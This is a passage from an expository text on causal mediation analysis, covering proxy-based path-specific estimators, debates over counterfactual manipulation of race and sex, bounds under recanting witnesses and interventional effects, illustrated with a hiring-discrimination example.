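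They then applied the method to a US survey that has followed young people since 1997. They compared a college-preparatory track in high school with a general track and estimated the effect on adult hourly wages through cognitive test scores. The hidden witness was non-cognitive traits such as self-discipline. Lateness, absences and homework time served as Z, and suspensions, fights and arrests as W. The path through test scores raised wages by $3.18 an hour (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 5.20) when everything else was held at its college-track value, but lowered them by $3.47 (0.46 to 6.47) when everything else was held at its general-track value.

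Wu and colleagues suggest that cognitive gains may bring no benefit without matching non-cognitive skills. A reversal that large could also come from bad proxies. The proxies are valid only under two doubtful assumptions: that homework time has no effect on test scores once we know a student's traits and track, and that being on the college track does nothing to keep students out of trouble.

### Proxies for a cause that affects everything

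In *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider the reverse case, where the witness (which they call D) is measured but a hidden variable U affects A, L, M and Y. Earlier methods by Miles and others allowed a hidden cause only of L and Y, the case that passed the district test above. When U affects all four variables, the graph alone is not enough to compute any of these effects.

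Here the proxies W and Z stand in for U. Given U, W must be independent of A, L and M. Given U and A, Z must be independent of W, L, M and Y. The target is again the effect along A→M→Y, this time with A set to 1 along the other paths. The calculation needs three nested bridge functions. The first matches average outcomes in group 1, the second matches the first in the reference group, and the third matches the second in group 1. Averaging the third over the whole population gives the mean outcome when A is set to 0 only along A→M, and subtracting this from E[Y(1)] gives the effect.

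Bai and colleagues simulated 500 data sets of 1,000 people under five scenarios, four of which made some of the bridge functions wrong. The 95% intervals from their combined estimator contained the true value between 95.2% and 96.6% of the time. For a simpler weighting estimator, this coverage fell to 5.8% when its bridge functions were wrong. The combined estimator still works only if at least one of four sets of bridge functions is right, and it does not correct for invalid proxies.

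The application uses 174,042 US birth records from 2016 to 2024, for Asian mothers living outside California. Earlier studies had found, surprisingly, that adequate prenatal care raised the risk of preterm birth through preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. One possible explanation is that care leads women to quit smoking, and withdrawal aggravates preeclampsia. Smoking is a recanting witness because it also affects preterm birth through paths that don't involve preeclampsia. Bai and colleagues excluded the path through smoking and found that care lowered the risk of preterm birth through preeclampsia by 0.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.07), or about 6 births in 10,000.

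The sign is more plausible than before, but the proxies are again questionable. Marital status serves as Z and high blood pressure before pregnancy as W. This use of W assumes that this earlier high blood pressure has no direct effect on preeclampsia or on the care a woman receives. But doctors regard it as a major risk factor for preeclampsia and monitor pregnancies more closely in women who have it.

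Both methods recover only the effect along A→M→Y, which is edge consistent, and both still assume that potential outcomes under conflicting settings are independent given the relevant background variables. Wu and colleagues leave other pathways to future work. Proxies alone could not separate A→L→Y from A→L→M→Y, because even a perfect record of each applicant's schooling contains only one of L(0) and L(1).

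## Does it make sense to change a protected attribute along one path only?

The formulas for path-specific effects, including those that use proxies, assume that certain potential outcomes are independent even though nobody could observe them together. Some statisticians object to this assumption because no experiment can check it. The definitions also assume that a person can belong to one group for the employer's purposes and another for everything else, which some philosophers and legal scholars reject for race and sex.

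### What no trial can check

Suppose experience is the only mediator. The mediation formula gives the direct effect if M(0), the experience an applicant would have in the reference group, is independent of Y(1, m), the score the same applicant would get in group 1 with experience set to m. We can't check this even if we can set A, because we see M(0) only when A is 0 and Y(1, m) only when A is 1, so we never see both for the same applicant.

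*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) describes how researchers could, at least in principle, test the single-world assumptions. One trial randomizes A alone, and another randomizes both A and M, which gives four arms. If people assigned to M = m fare differently from people who reach M = m on their own, then M and Y have a hidden common cause and the graph is wrong.

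Some researchers have argued that it is hard to think of a realistic case in which the single-world assumptions hold but the multiple-worlds ones fail. Robins and colleagues respond with a hypothetical study of river blindness. Researchers randomly select some residents of a poor district for a trial (A = 1) of the drug ivermectin (M), and the outcome Y is poor vision nine months later. The trial assigns the drug at random, while residents outside it decide whether to buy the drug from local shops. The drug sometimes provokes an immune reaction that damages the eyes, and only trial participants have access to a clinic that can treat the reaction. Some people are keener than others on medical treatment, but the researchers do not measure this.

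We can add some invented figures. Half the residents are keen. Outside the trial, the keen residents take ivermectin and the others do not. In the trial, the keen participants who receive ivermectin also use the clinic. Poor vision affects 40% of people who do not take the drug, 30% of those who take it without using the clinic, and 10% of those who take it and use the clinic. The rates are then:

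| | Ivermectin | No ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| In the trial (A = 1) | 20% | 40% |
| Outside the trial (A = 0) | 30% | 40% |

A four-arm experiment would produce exactly these rates, so it would show no sign of a hidden common cause. Outside the trial, keenness affects who takes the drug but has no other effect on vision, because there is no clinic. In the trial, it affects vision but not who takes the drug.

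Y(1, M(0)) describes how people would fare if they had the clinic but chose for themselves whether to take ivermectin. The keen half would take the drug and use the clinic, so 10% of them would have poor vision, compared with 40% of the rest, for an average of 25%. The mediation formula gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%, because it treats the people who choose the drug as no keener than anyone else. The rate without the clinic is 35%, so the formula gives the clinic's benefit as 5 percentage points instead of the correct 10.

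The same thing could happen in hiring. Suppose assertiveness helps people gain experience only if they are in the reference group, and lowers their scores only if they are in group 1. M(0) and Y(1, m) would then be related, but no experiment on group and experience would reveal it. Robins and colleagues accept that a clean four-arm result should make us more confident in the stronger assumptions. We would still need to consider what else might differ between the two settings.

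### Splitting the attribute into components

Robins and colleagues propose a way to make such claims testable. They noticed that when Pearl argued that direct effects matter in practice, he described interventions that did not manipulate the mediator. Their main example is again the nicotine-free cigarette. Let A be smoking, M high blood pressure and Y a heart attack. Suppose nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, while the rest of the cigarette harms the heart without affecting blood pressure.

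We can then split smoking into two components, nicotine (N) and everything else (O). The expanded graph has the paths A→N→M→Y and A→O→Y. In existing data both components always equal A, because smokers get both and non-smokers get neither. But someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes has N = 0 and O = 1. Their blood pressure is what it would be if they did not smoke, but the other toxins still reach their heart. Their outcome is therefore the nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)), which is now the result of an ordinary intervention on N and O.

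We do not need data on anyone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes. In the expanded graph, the g-formula requires the distribution of blood pressure when N = 0, which non-smokers provide, and the heart attack rate at each level of blood pressure when O = 1, which smokers provide. The result is

E[Y(n=0, o=1)] = Σ E[Y | A=1, M=m] × P(M=m | A=0).

This is the same expression that the multiple-worlds model gives for E[Y(1, M(0))], but here the single-world assumptions for the expanded graph are enough to justify it. An experiment can also prove it wrong. Once nicotine-free cigarettes are on sale, researchers can assign them to a random sample of smokers and compare the heart attack rate with the prediction. A trial with all four combinations of N and O can check the two conditions behind the formula separately:

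- The other components must not change the distribution of blood pressure.
- Among people with the same blood pressure, nicotine must not change the heart attack rate.

The components have to be real things that someone could change separately. If an analyst just copied the column for A twice and labeled the copies N and O, the independences that the expanded graph implies would hold automatically, so they would not be evidence that A has such components.

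In the river blindness example, the separate component is the clinic. Opening it to people who choose their own treatment would produce the 25% rate, which is the correct value of the nested counterfactual. The formula gives a different rate because of a hidden common cause, and the experiment would reveal this error.

### Where the two approaches part

The component intervention and the nested counterfactual give the same outcome for each person when each component acts only through its own arrow. If nicotine also damaged the heart directly, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would still have a clear result, but it would no longer be Y(1, M(0)).

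In the hiring graph, we would need one component for each arrow from A: A→L, A→M and A→Y. The eight combinations of their values are the eight rows of the earlier table of mean scores. Two combinations, all 0 and all 1, occur in ordinary data, and the other six would be new arms in an eight-arm trial. Robins and colleagues prove that every edge consistent nested counterfactual equals the result of an intervention on such components. If the single-world assumptions hold for the expanded graph, the edge g-formula gives the counterfactual's distribution.

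This correspondence breaks down at a recanting witness. Suppose group has only two components, N, which affects experience, and O, which affects the score. Schooling might respond to either component or to both. The mean score with N = 0 and O = 1 depends on which is true:

| Schooling responds to | Mean score | Matching nested counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 0.392 | Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0))) |
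| O only | 0.288 | Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1))) |
| both N and O | not identified | none |

In the last row, an applicant's schooling reflects both N = 0 and O = 1, so it may equal neither L(0) nor L(1). A trial could measure the resulting score, but this score is not a counterfactual of the original graph.

With experience as the mediator, the direct effect requires Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0))), in which the employer sees one level of schooling and the applicant's experience reflects another. No setting of the components can produce this, because each setting gives an applicant only one level of schooling. Robins and colleagues hold that a counterfactual is well defined only if a corresponding intervention exists. The effect along A→L→Y alone therefore has no clear meaning in this graph on their view, but in Pearl's view it is meaningful but unidentified.

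### Are race and sex separate from their effects?

A manufacturer can remove nicotine from a cigarette, but it is less clear what we could remove from race or sex. Statisticians often quote the slogan "no causation without manipulation", associated with Paul Holland and Donald Rubin. Nobody can change an applicant's race just before an employer reads the application, and almost everything else about the applicant developed after their race was assigned.

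Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that this debate misses the real problem. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. Makeup gets around the practical obstacles to changing someone's race, but it changes only the signs of race. On the constructivist view, which Kohler-Hausmann says most academics accept, race is a social status that slavery, segregation and unequal access to jobs created. On this view, it makes no sense to imagine a white Eddie Murphy who is otherwise the same, because living as a Black man shaped everything else about him.

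Kohler-Hausmann traces the consequences in court through 18 sting cases in New York, in which none of the 95 defendants was white. The judge refused even to order the government to hand over evidence about how it chose its targets, partly because the defendants could not point to comparable white suspects whom agents had passed over. (Kohler-Hausmann submitted an expert report in the case.) She argues that if race is only an attribute to isolate, there is no limit to the other differences a court can ask people to hold constant, so we need a moral view about which differences may count. The test in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which holds everything but race the same, is open to the same criticism. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) objects that the test reduces race to skin type.

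Path-specific effects can also count harm that runs through schooling or housing, but they still start by switching race from one value to another at the top of a diagram, a point made in an essay in Phenomenal World (2019).

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct the objection at causal graphs themselves. To switch off one arrow, we must assume modularity, which means that we can change each mechanism without altering the others. They argue that this assumption fails when a supposed effect is part of what makes the category what it is. In their analogy, belief in papal infallibility is part of what Catholicism is rather than an effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a temple, we could not assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing or affected people's treatment in the same way.

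Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants but only 35% of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The usual causal graph has an arrow from sex to department choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially, rather than an effect of it. Rejecting people for having attached earlobes might be irrational or unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. So the direct effect of sex is objectionable partly because of the patterns that the graph labels indirect effects.

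In the hiring example, the employer might deduct 0.1 because group 1 has a reputation for poor schooling. If the whole group caught up in schooling, the reputation might fade and the deduction might disappear. We could model part of this with a larger graph in which one applicant's score depends on other people's schooling. The deeper objection is that a group without the disadvantage would be a different social category, so we could not learn from today's data how employers would treat it.

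This matters most for predictions about reforms that would change a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine changing one feature of one person, such as a Catholic who stops going to Mass. Changing a single application does not change the group's social meaning. The figure of −0.100 can therefore still describe how this employer treats applications now, even if it poorly predicts what the employer would do after a reform.

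### Changing what the employer perceives

The most common reply is to intervene on the employer instead of the applicant. Kohler-Hausmann credits the most careful version of this reply to Greiner and Rubin. The treatment is then the race the employer perceives, and it begins at the moment of perception. The applicant's schooling and experience came earlier, so we can hold them fixed. Résumé experiments work this way, although Kohler-Hausmann notes that researchers control the signal they send, not what the employer perceives.

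This reply also addresses the first doubt for A→Y. Suppose we take real applications from the reference group and give them names typical of group 1. The applicants gained their schooling and experience with A = 0, but the employer sees A = 1. If the name carries the entire direct effect, the mean score falls from 0.492 to 0.392, and this drop measures the direct effect without any assumption about independence between conflicting settings. Robins and colleagues point out that one separable component is enough for this, since the attribute itself can serve as the other.

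A name will rarely match the arrow exactly, because it may also suggest social class and does not convey an accent that an interviewer would notice. Researchers who write fictitious résumés can also measure the effect only for the kinds of applicant they invent.

The choice of moment also affects which influences count as direct. In a case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, an expert compared what happened to Latino and other drivers in 20,059 stops. The judge complained that the analysis left out factors such as the driver's attitude toward the officer. But the officer had already seen the driver by then, so the driver's attitude, or the officer's account of it, could result from perceived ethnicity. Similarly, if the treatment begins when an employer reads a name, anything that happens at a later interview is a mediator.

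Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such experiments can produce evidence of discrimination, but she argues that they persuade us because we already believe that people with those credentials deserve the same treatment, not because they isolate the effect of race. A name can also change how an employer reads the rest of a résumé, so the two versions may differ in more than race. The dispute matters because many researchers equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) warn that if the two are the same, these studies could establish or discredit claims in court.

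This reply covers A→Y well but the other paths less fully. Experiments on earlier employers could measure the hiring refusals that deprive members of group 1 of work experience, which are part of what the arrow A→M represents. The reply is harder to apply to A→L, because schooling builds up over many years and no single decision-maker controls it.

### Race as a bundle of components

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose breaking race into elements instead of treating it as one unchangeable characteristic. They recommend two kinds of study. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, as in the résumé experiments. The other uses differences within a racial group to estimate the effect of an element that someone could change.

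The second design can measure effects along paths that changing a name cannot. For example, a housing program might move some families in group 1 to neighborhoods with better schools. Comparing their children with others in the same group would show how schooling and later scores respond, and because the program moves only a few families, the meaning of the group would stay much the same. If the neighborhood affected only schooling and explained the whole gap in schooling between the groups, the study would show a gain of 0.092 in the mean score. Because everyone in the study belongs to group 1, this gain is the joint effect of the two paths through L when the other arrows carry 1. It differs from the joint effect measured from the reference condition, which is −0.104.

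Both conditions are hard to meet. A neighborhood also affects who hears about jobs, so it probably acts on A→M as well as A→L. If it accounted for all of both arrows, the study would give the combined effect of every indirect path, −0.168, but could not divide that effect among the paths. More likely, it accounts for only part of each arrow, and the rest of the effect comes from components that nobody has studied. Even a perfect set of components could not separate the two paths through schooling.

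### Leaving race as it is

The third reply avoids changing race at all. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) interpret a regression of an outcome on race that adjusts for early-life socioeconomic status. Under certain conditions, the coefficient for race measures how much inequality would remain if an intervention gave the groups the same distribution of early-life socioeconomic status. In *Rejoinder* (2014), they say they wanted a causal reading that did not require altering race itself.

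If we treat schooling as the early circumstance, giving group 1 the reference group's schooling again raises its mean score by 0.092, which shrinks the gap from 0.268 to 0.176. Equalizing schooling and experience together leaves a gap of 0.100, the same size as the direct effect. We can read both results as predictions about reforms if schooling and experience share no hidden causes with the score and the employer's scoring rule does not change. This approach covers the same bundles of paths as the edge g-formula, but it estimates what a change in schooling or experience would achieve and does not attribute the remaining gap to race.

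VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger reading, in which the coefficient represents the joint effect of physical appearance, parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. That reading requires us to imagine changing all of these, which brings back the original difficulty.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also object to the weaker reading. They argue that knowing how a group would fare if socioeconomic backgrounds were equal does not necessarily tell us whether a practice is discriminatory in the present world. One reason, in the hiring example, is that the gap of 0.176 that remains after equalizing schooling includes both the employer's deduction and the experience that applicants lost because of earlier employers, so we cannot tell from it how much this employer is responsible for.

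## How closely can a blocked path effect be bounded?

The records do not identify the separate effects of the two paths through schooling, but they do bound each one. With A→Y and A→M already set to group 1's value, switching A→L lowers the mean score from 0.316 to 0.224, a change of −0.092. The effects along A→L→Y and A→L→M→Y must sum to this change. The split between them depends on one unknown number, which the observed schooling rates restrict to a range.

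### Finding the range

Let q be the share of applicants who would finish school whichever group they were in. Since 60% would finish in the reference group and 40% in group 1, a share of 0.6 − q would finish only in the reference group and 0.4 − q only in group 1. The share who would finish in neither group is also q, because the four shares add up to 1.

Suppose we switch A→L→Y first. The employer now sees the schooling that applicants would have in group 1, while their experience still reflects the schooling they would have in the reference group. Under the multiple-worlds assumptions, these four types of applicant differ only in their schooling, so we can work out a mean score for each from the records of group 1:

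| Would finish school in | Share | Schooling the employer sees | Chance of experience | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both groups | q | 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| the reference group only | 0.6 − q | 0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| group 1 only | 0.4 − q | 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| neither group | q | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Multiplying each score by its share and adding the results gives an overall mean of 0.192 + 0.12q. The two effects are the steps down to this mean and on from it:

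A→L→Y: (0.192 + 0.12q) − 0.316 = −0.124 + 0.12q

A→L→M→Y: 0.224 − (0.192 + 0.12q) = 0.032 − 0.12q

No share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.4. The effect along A→L→Y is therefore between −0.124 and −0.076, and the effect along A→L→M→Y is between −0.016 and +0.032, so the sign of the second effect is unknown.

Losing schooling could raise scores through experience. If q is 0, the 40% of applicants whom the employer sees as having finished school are exactly those whose experience reflects not having finished. Switching A→L→M→Y raises their chance of having experience by 40 percentage points, and the employer gives them 0.5 for it, which adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.080 to the mean. The switch lowers the other 60%'s chance by the same amount, but the employer would have given them only 0.2 for experience, so the mean loses 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048.

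The coefficient on q, 0.12, is the interaction in the scoring rule (0.3) times the effect of schooling on the chance of experience (0.4). If either were zero, the term in q would be zero. The bounds are narrow here because both are moderate.

The order in which we switch the two paths also matters. If we switch A→L→M→Y first, its effect is between −0.088 and −0.040, and the effect along A→L→Y is between −0.052 and −0.004. Both effects are then known to be negative, but the ranges do not overlap with the earlier ones. An analyst with no reason to prefer either order would have to allow for any value from −0.124 to −0.004 for A→L→Y.

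### Assumptions that give a single answer

An analyst who wants one number instead of a range has to assume something more.

**No interaction between schooling and experience.** If experience is worth the same to all applicants, the pairing of L(0) and L(1) does not matter. Le and colleagues show that both effects are then identified when the outcome model is linear. We can test this assumption against records, which contradict it in our example.

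An analyst who ignored this and fitted an additive regression to group 1's records would get coefficients of 0.32 for schooling and 0.35 for experience. The estimated effects would be −0.2 × 0.32 = −0.064 along A→L→Y and −0.2 × 0.4 × 0.35 = −0.028 along A→L→M→Y. They add up to the correct −0.092, so nothing looks wrong. Yet both estimates lie outside the bounds, whichever path we switch first, because they fall between the values for the two orders.

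**Monotonicity** assumes that being in group 1 never helps anyone finish school. Then nobody would finish only in group 1, so q = 0.4 and the effects are −0.076 and −0.016. This is plausible if group membership only creates obstacles. A scholarship reserved for group 1 would violate it, as would parents who push their children harder because they expect employers to discriminate. Records showing more schooling in group 1 would refute monotonicity, but no pattern in the records could confirm it.

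Small violations of the assumption make little difference. If 5% of applicants would finish school only in group 1, the effects become −0.082 and −0.010. The effect along A→L→M→Y stays negative until that share passes 13%.

With more than two levels of schooling, monotonicity is not enough. If the levels are no diploma, a diploma and a degree, and nobody's schooling rises in group 1, we still would not know whether the people missing from the top level had dropped one level or two. Valtanen, Härkänen and colleagues (2026), in *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder*, faced this problem in a Finnish trial of diabetes prevention. They wanted to estimate the part of the benefit that came through weight loss, and the witness was a three-level score for diet and exercise. Even under monotonicity, the analyst had to supply one quantity.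 Monotonicity also implied conditions on the observed distributions of the score, so they could partly check the assumption.

If schooling is measured in years, we could assume a linear model in which L equals a constant, plus a fixed effect of group, plus a random error. Le and colleagues require only that the errors be independent and average zero, although analysts often assume they are normal too. Both effects are then identified, even if schooling and experience interact in the score.

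The linear model requires group membership to change everyone's schooling by the same amount, at least among people with the same measured background. Schooling in the two groups could follow identical bell curves centered two years apart because everybody lost two years, or because some people lost six and others gained. The data fit the model equally well in both cases. The model also cannot describe a yes-or-no variable such as finishing school, because group membership cannot change one person's value by a fraction such as 0.2.

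It is tempting to treat L(0) and L(1) as independent, which would give q = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The table shows how this compares with the other assumptions when we switch A→L→Y first:

| Added assumption | q | A→L→Y | A→L→M→Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 0.4 | −0.124 to −0.076 | −0.016 to +0.032 |
| L(0) and L(1) independent | 0.24 | −0.095 | +0.003 |
| monotonicity | 0.4 | −0.076 | −0.016 |
| no interaction (false here) | not needed | −0.064 | −0.028 |

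Independence, which is implausible because both values belong to the same person, changes the sign of the effect along A→L→M→Y.

Better data can sometimes make an assumption unnecessary. Suppose half the applicants in each group have parents who can pay for tutoring, and that this affects nothing except schooling. Among these applicants, 90% would finish school in the reference group and 70% in group 1. Among the rest, the figures are 30% and 10%, so the overall rates are still 60% and 40%. At least 60% of the applicants whose parents can pay must finish in both groups, since 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, and at most 70% can. In the other half, the share is between 0 and 10%. The overall share, q, must then be between 0.3 and 0.4, which puts the effect along A→L→Y between −0.088 and −0.076 and the effect along A→L→M→Y between −0.016 and −0.004. Both effects are therefore negative, even without the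 monotonicity assumption.

### A general method for finding bounds

Larger graphs have more than one unknown. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, give a method that works for any causal graph whose variables have a limited number of values, including graphs with hidden common causes. They developed it for a family of fairness measures based on path-specific effects. It has four steps:

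1. For each variable, list every possible rule for responding to its direct causes. For schooling in our example, the rules are the four types in the first table.
2. Assign an unknown probability to each combination of rules.
3. Require these probabilities to reproduce the observed data.
4. Find the smallest and largest values of the effect that meet this requirement.

The effect and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, so linear programming can solve the last step. The bounds are as tight as possible because the search covers every causal model that fits the graph and the data.

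The number of unknowns grows quickly. The hiring graph has 2 rules for group, 4 for schooling, 16 for experience and 256 for the score, or 32,768 combinations. But Wu and colleagues point out that if a recanting witness is the only obstacle, only the witness needs to be divided into types. That leaves the four shares in our table, and the linear program can be solved by trying q = 0 and q = 0.4.

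On simulated data with four two-valued variables and no hidden common causes, the method bounded the path-specific effect between 0.177 and 0.184. The true value was 0.179. An earlier method gave bounds of −0.261 and 0.266 on the same data. With a tolerance of 0.1, the new bounds show that the decisions were discriminatory, whereas the old ones could not show whether they were.

The results were much weaker with a hidden common cause. The intervals for the effect in four subgroups all contained the true value, but each was exactly 1 wide. For one subgroup, the effect was 0.151 and the bounds were −0.455 and 0.545. The subgroup's baseline rate alone would have been enough to give an interval of the same width, because the other probability in the comparison has to be between 0 and 1.

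Wu and colleagues also used Adult, a standard income dataset, with 65,123 records. Their bounds were tighter than an earlier method's in six of eight subgroups and the same in the other two. But these bounds were on total effects within subgroups, so the paper does not show how tight path-specific bounds would be on real data.

### How much the multiple-worlds assumptions contribute

The range for q comes from the observed schooling rates alone, but the bounds on the two effects through schooling also rely on the multiple-worlds assumptions. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (Miles, Kanki and colleagues, 2015) derives bounds with and without these assumptions for the whole effect through a mediator when the treatment also affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome. In the hiring example, this is the effect through experience along both A→M→Y and A→L→M→Y, with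 the other two paths already switched on.

With the multiple-worlds assumptions, the same reasoning as before gives −0.032 − 0.12q, so the effect is between −0.080 and −0.032. Without them, we must allow any relationship between M(0), the experience applicants would have in the reference group, and Y(1, m), their result in group 1 with experience set to m:

- 64% would have experience in the reference group, and 40% would pass in group 1 if everyone had experience. Between 4% and 40% of applicants belong to both sets.
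- 36% would have no experience in the reference group, and 8% would pass in group 1 if nobody had experience. Between 0% and 8% belong to both sets.

The pass rate with group 1's treatment and the reference group's experience is therefore between 4% and 48%. Subtracting it from the actual 22.4% gives an effect between −0.256 and +0.184. This interval includes zero and is nine times as wide as the other one, whose precision comes almost entirely from untestable assumptions.

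Miles and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of 6,627 HIV patients in Nigeria. They compared two drug combinations and asked how much of the difference in treatment failure came through patients' adherence in the second half of the first year. The recanting witnesses were toxic side effects and adherence in the first six months.

An analyst who accepted the multiple-worlds assumptions could reach opposite conclusions. Ignoring the witnesses gave a very small but statistically significant negative effect through adherence. Assuming no interaction between adherence and the witnesses gave a significant positive effect, although a test suggested that this assumption was false. Assuming monotonicity gave an imprecise estimate that was not significant, and its confidence interval was wider than the one for the bounds computed without this assumption.

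Without the multiple-worlds assumptions, the bounds were wide and included zero. Miles and colleagues suspected that side effects and treatment failure shared hidden biological causes. If so, only the wide bounds that account for the witnesses are valid.

### Intervals that depend on a prior

Rho and colleagues also report ranges, but these are not worst-case bounds. Their method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible causal models, and samples many models that fit the data. It calculates the effect in each model and reports the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results. It works for any variables with a finite number of values and allows hidden common causes. In a simulation with 50,000 observations, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

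Such an interval can look more informative than the data warrant. If our prior made every value of q from 0 to 0.4 equally likely, we would report a 67% chance that the effect along A→L→M→Y is positive, because it is positive whenever q is below 0.267. No amount of data would change this figure, since the records provide no information about where q lies within its range. Rho and colleagues note that one can instead report the smallest and largest effects in the sample, which approximates the worst-case bounds.

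Rho and colleagues apply their method to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, to estimate how a defendant's race, age and sex affect the chance of a score above 5 out of 10. The interval for the spurious effect of race is narrow, from 0.235 to 0.277. But the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by construction, because the graph they inferred from the data and background knowledge has no directed path from race to the score. They mention that racial bias could affect a defendant's criminal record, and that would be such a path. The intervals do not account for the possibility that the graph is wrong.

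For age, the graph does have directed paths. For defendants in one age group, the direct effect of being over 30 instead of under 30 on the chance of a high score was between −0.235 and +0.001. A version of this effect averaged over all defendants was between −0.004 and +0.098, so its range was mostly positive instead of mostly negative. The effect through the number of prior offenses was between +0.051 and +0.243, so it was clearly positive.

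### How many people a path harms

An average effect can be identified even when the number of people harmed cannot. In our example, the direct effect of −0.100 is a fall in the pass rate from 49.2% to 39.2%. These two rates are consistent with 10% of applicants failing because of the direct path and nobody passing because of it, but also with 49.2% failing because of it and 39.2% passing because of it.

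Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, develop bounds for this share. They define direct harm as the probability that a person's outcome is worse under Y(1, M(0)) than under Y(0, M(0)), and indirect harm as the probability that it is worse under Y(1, M(1)) than under Y(1, M(0)). To identify the distribution of each outcome, the method assumes that the analyst has measured all confounders and that the treatment affects no confounder of the mediator and the outcome. It therefore does not cover recanting witnesses. The pairing of the two outcomes within each person remains unknown. The researchers bound the harm separately for people with each set of background characteristics and then average the bounds, which makes them tighter, as in the tutoring example.

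In a simulation, the direct path harmed 41% of people, and the best possible bounds were 22% and 45%. The indirect path harmed 22%, with bounds of 18% and 80%. From samples of 5,000 people, the estimator produced intervals averaging 31 percentage points wide for direct harm and 72 for indirect harm.

They then analyzed Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that randomly offered families vouchers to move to neighborhoods with less poverty. The outcome was adults' mental health, and the mediator was the poverty of the neighborhoods where they lived:

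| Harm to mental health | Estimated bounds | After allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| through neighborhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
| total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the vouchers harmed at least 27% of participants through channels other than neighborhood poverty, although earlier studies found that adults' mental health improved on average. That would require very large differences between participants. For the lower bound to reach 32%, the direct path must raise the chance of falling below some level of mental health by 32 percentage points, averaged across participants' backgrounds. The level is chosen separately for each background to make the increase as large as possible.

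The split between direct and indirect harm is also open to doubt. The experiment randomized the vouchers but not how long families stayed in better-off neighborhoods. A family that lost touch with friends after moving might return to its old neighborhood sooner and also suffer more distress. The loss of friends would then be a recanting witness, and the analysis adjusts only for characteristics measured before the move.

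## What can be measured in place of a blocked path effect?

Bounds on a blocked effect are often too wide to act on. An analyst who needs a single number can instead estimate a different quantity that the data can identify. In some fields this need arises constantly. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* warns that in research on health inequalities, the exposure almost always affects some variable that confounds the mediator and the outcome, because socioeconomic circumstances influence nearly every part of life. Statisticians have proposed several substitutes, but none estimates the blocked effect itself, and in the hiring example some fall outside its possible range.

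### Reporting the paths together

The simplest substitute is a single combined effect for all the paths that begin with the same arrow. Le and colleagues cite VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins (2014) for the averages this requires. For the two paths through schooling, this combined effect is the −0.092 calculated earlier, which measures how much the group's lower schooling reduces its outcome by any route.

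Bundling the paths through education means we can't separate the part of the effect that runs directly from education to the outcome from the part that also runs through experience. An education ministry that wants to raise graduation rates may not need this split, because extra schooling would help applicants both ways. A court judging a diploma requirement, as in *Griggs*, would need it. Bundling also doesn't let us measure the whole effect through experience.

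### Drawing a value at random

Interventional effects replace a person's own counterfactual value with a random draw from a group's distribution. The draw is unrelated to anything else about the person, except any background characteristics the analyst matches on, so we never need to know how L(0) and L(1) are paired.

Suppose A→Y and A→M carry group 1's value, and the employer sees the schooling each applicant would have in group 1, where 40% finish school. For the path through experience, we draw each applicant's schooling at random from the reference group, where 60% finish. Then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44% have experience, independent of the schooling the employer sees. The mean score is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.2208. The step from 0.316 to this mean gives −0.0952 for A→L→Y, and the step from this mean to 0.224 gives +0.0032 for A→L→M→Y.

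These are the same figures we got earlier by assuming that L(0) and L(1) are independent. Here we assume nothing about how the two are related in real people, but the figures describe a world in which a lottery decides part of each applicant's history.

Using the lottery in only one of the averages we compare can give nonzero path effects when there are none. Suppose 60% finished school in both groups because group had no effect on anyone's schooling. Neither path could then carry an effect, but the same calculation would give −0.0288 and +0.0288. The lottery breaks the association between schooling and experience, which lowers the average because the employer rewards having both.

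The usual interventional effects avoid this by using random draws on both sides of each comparison. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, describes the version that VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed for a whole mediator. To measure the indirect effect through experience, we assign experience by lottery to members of group 1, who keep their own schooling. The mean score is 0.2848 if 64% receive it, as in the reference group, and 0.1952 if 36% do, as in group 1. The interventional indirect effect is the second mean minus the first, −0.0896.

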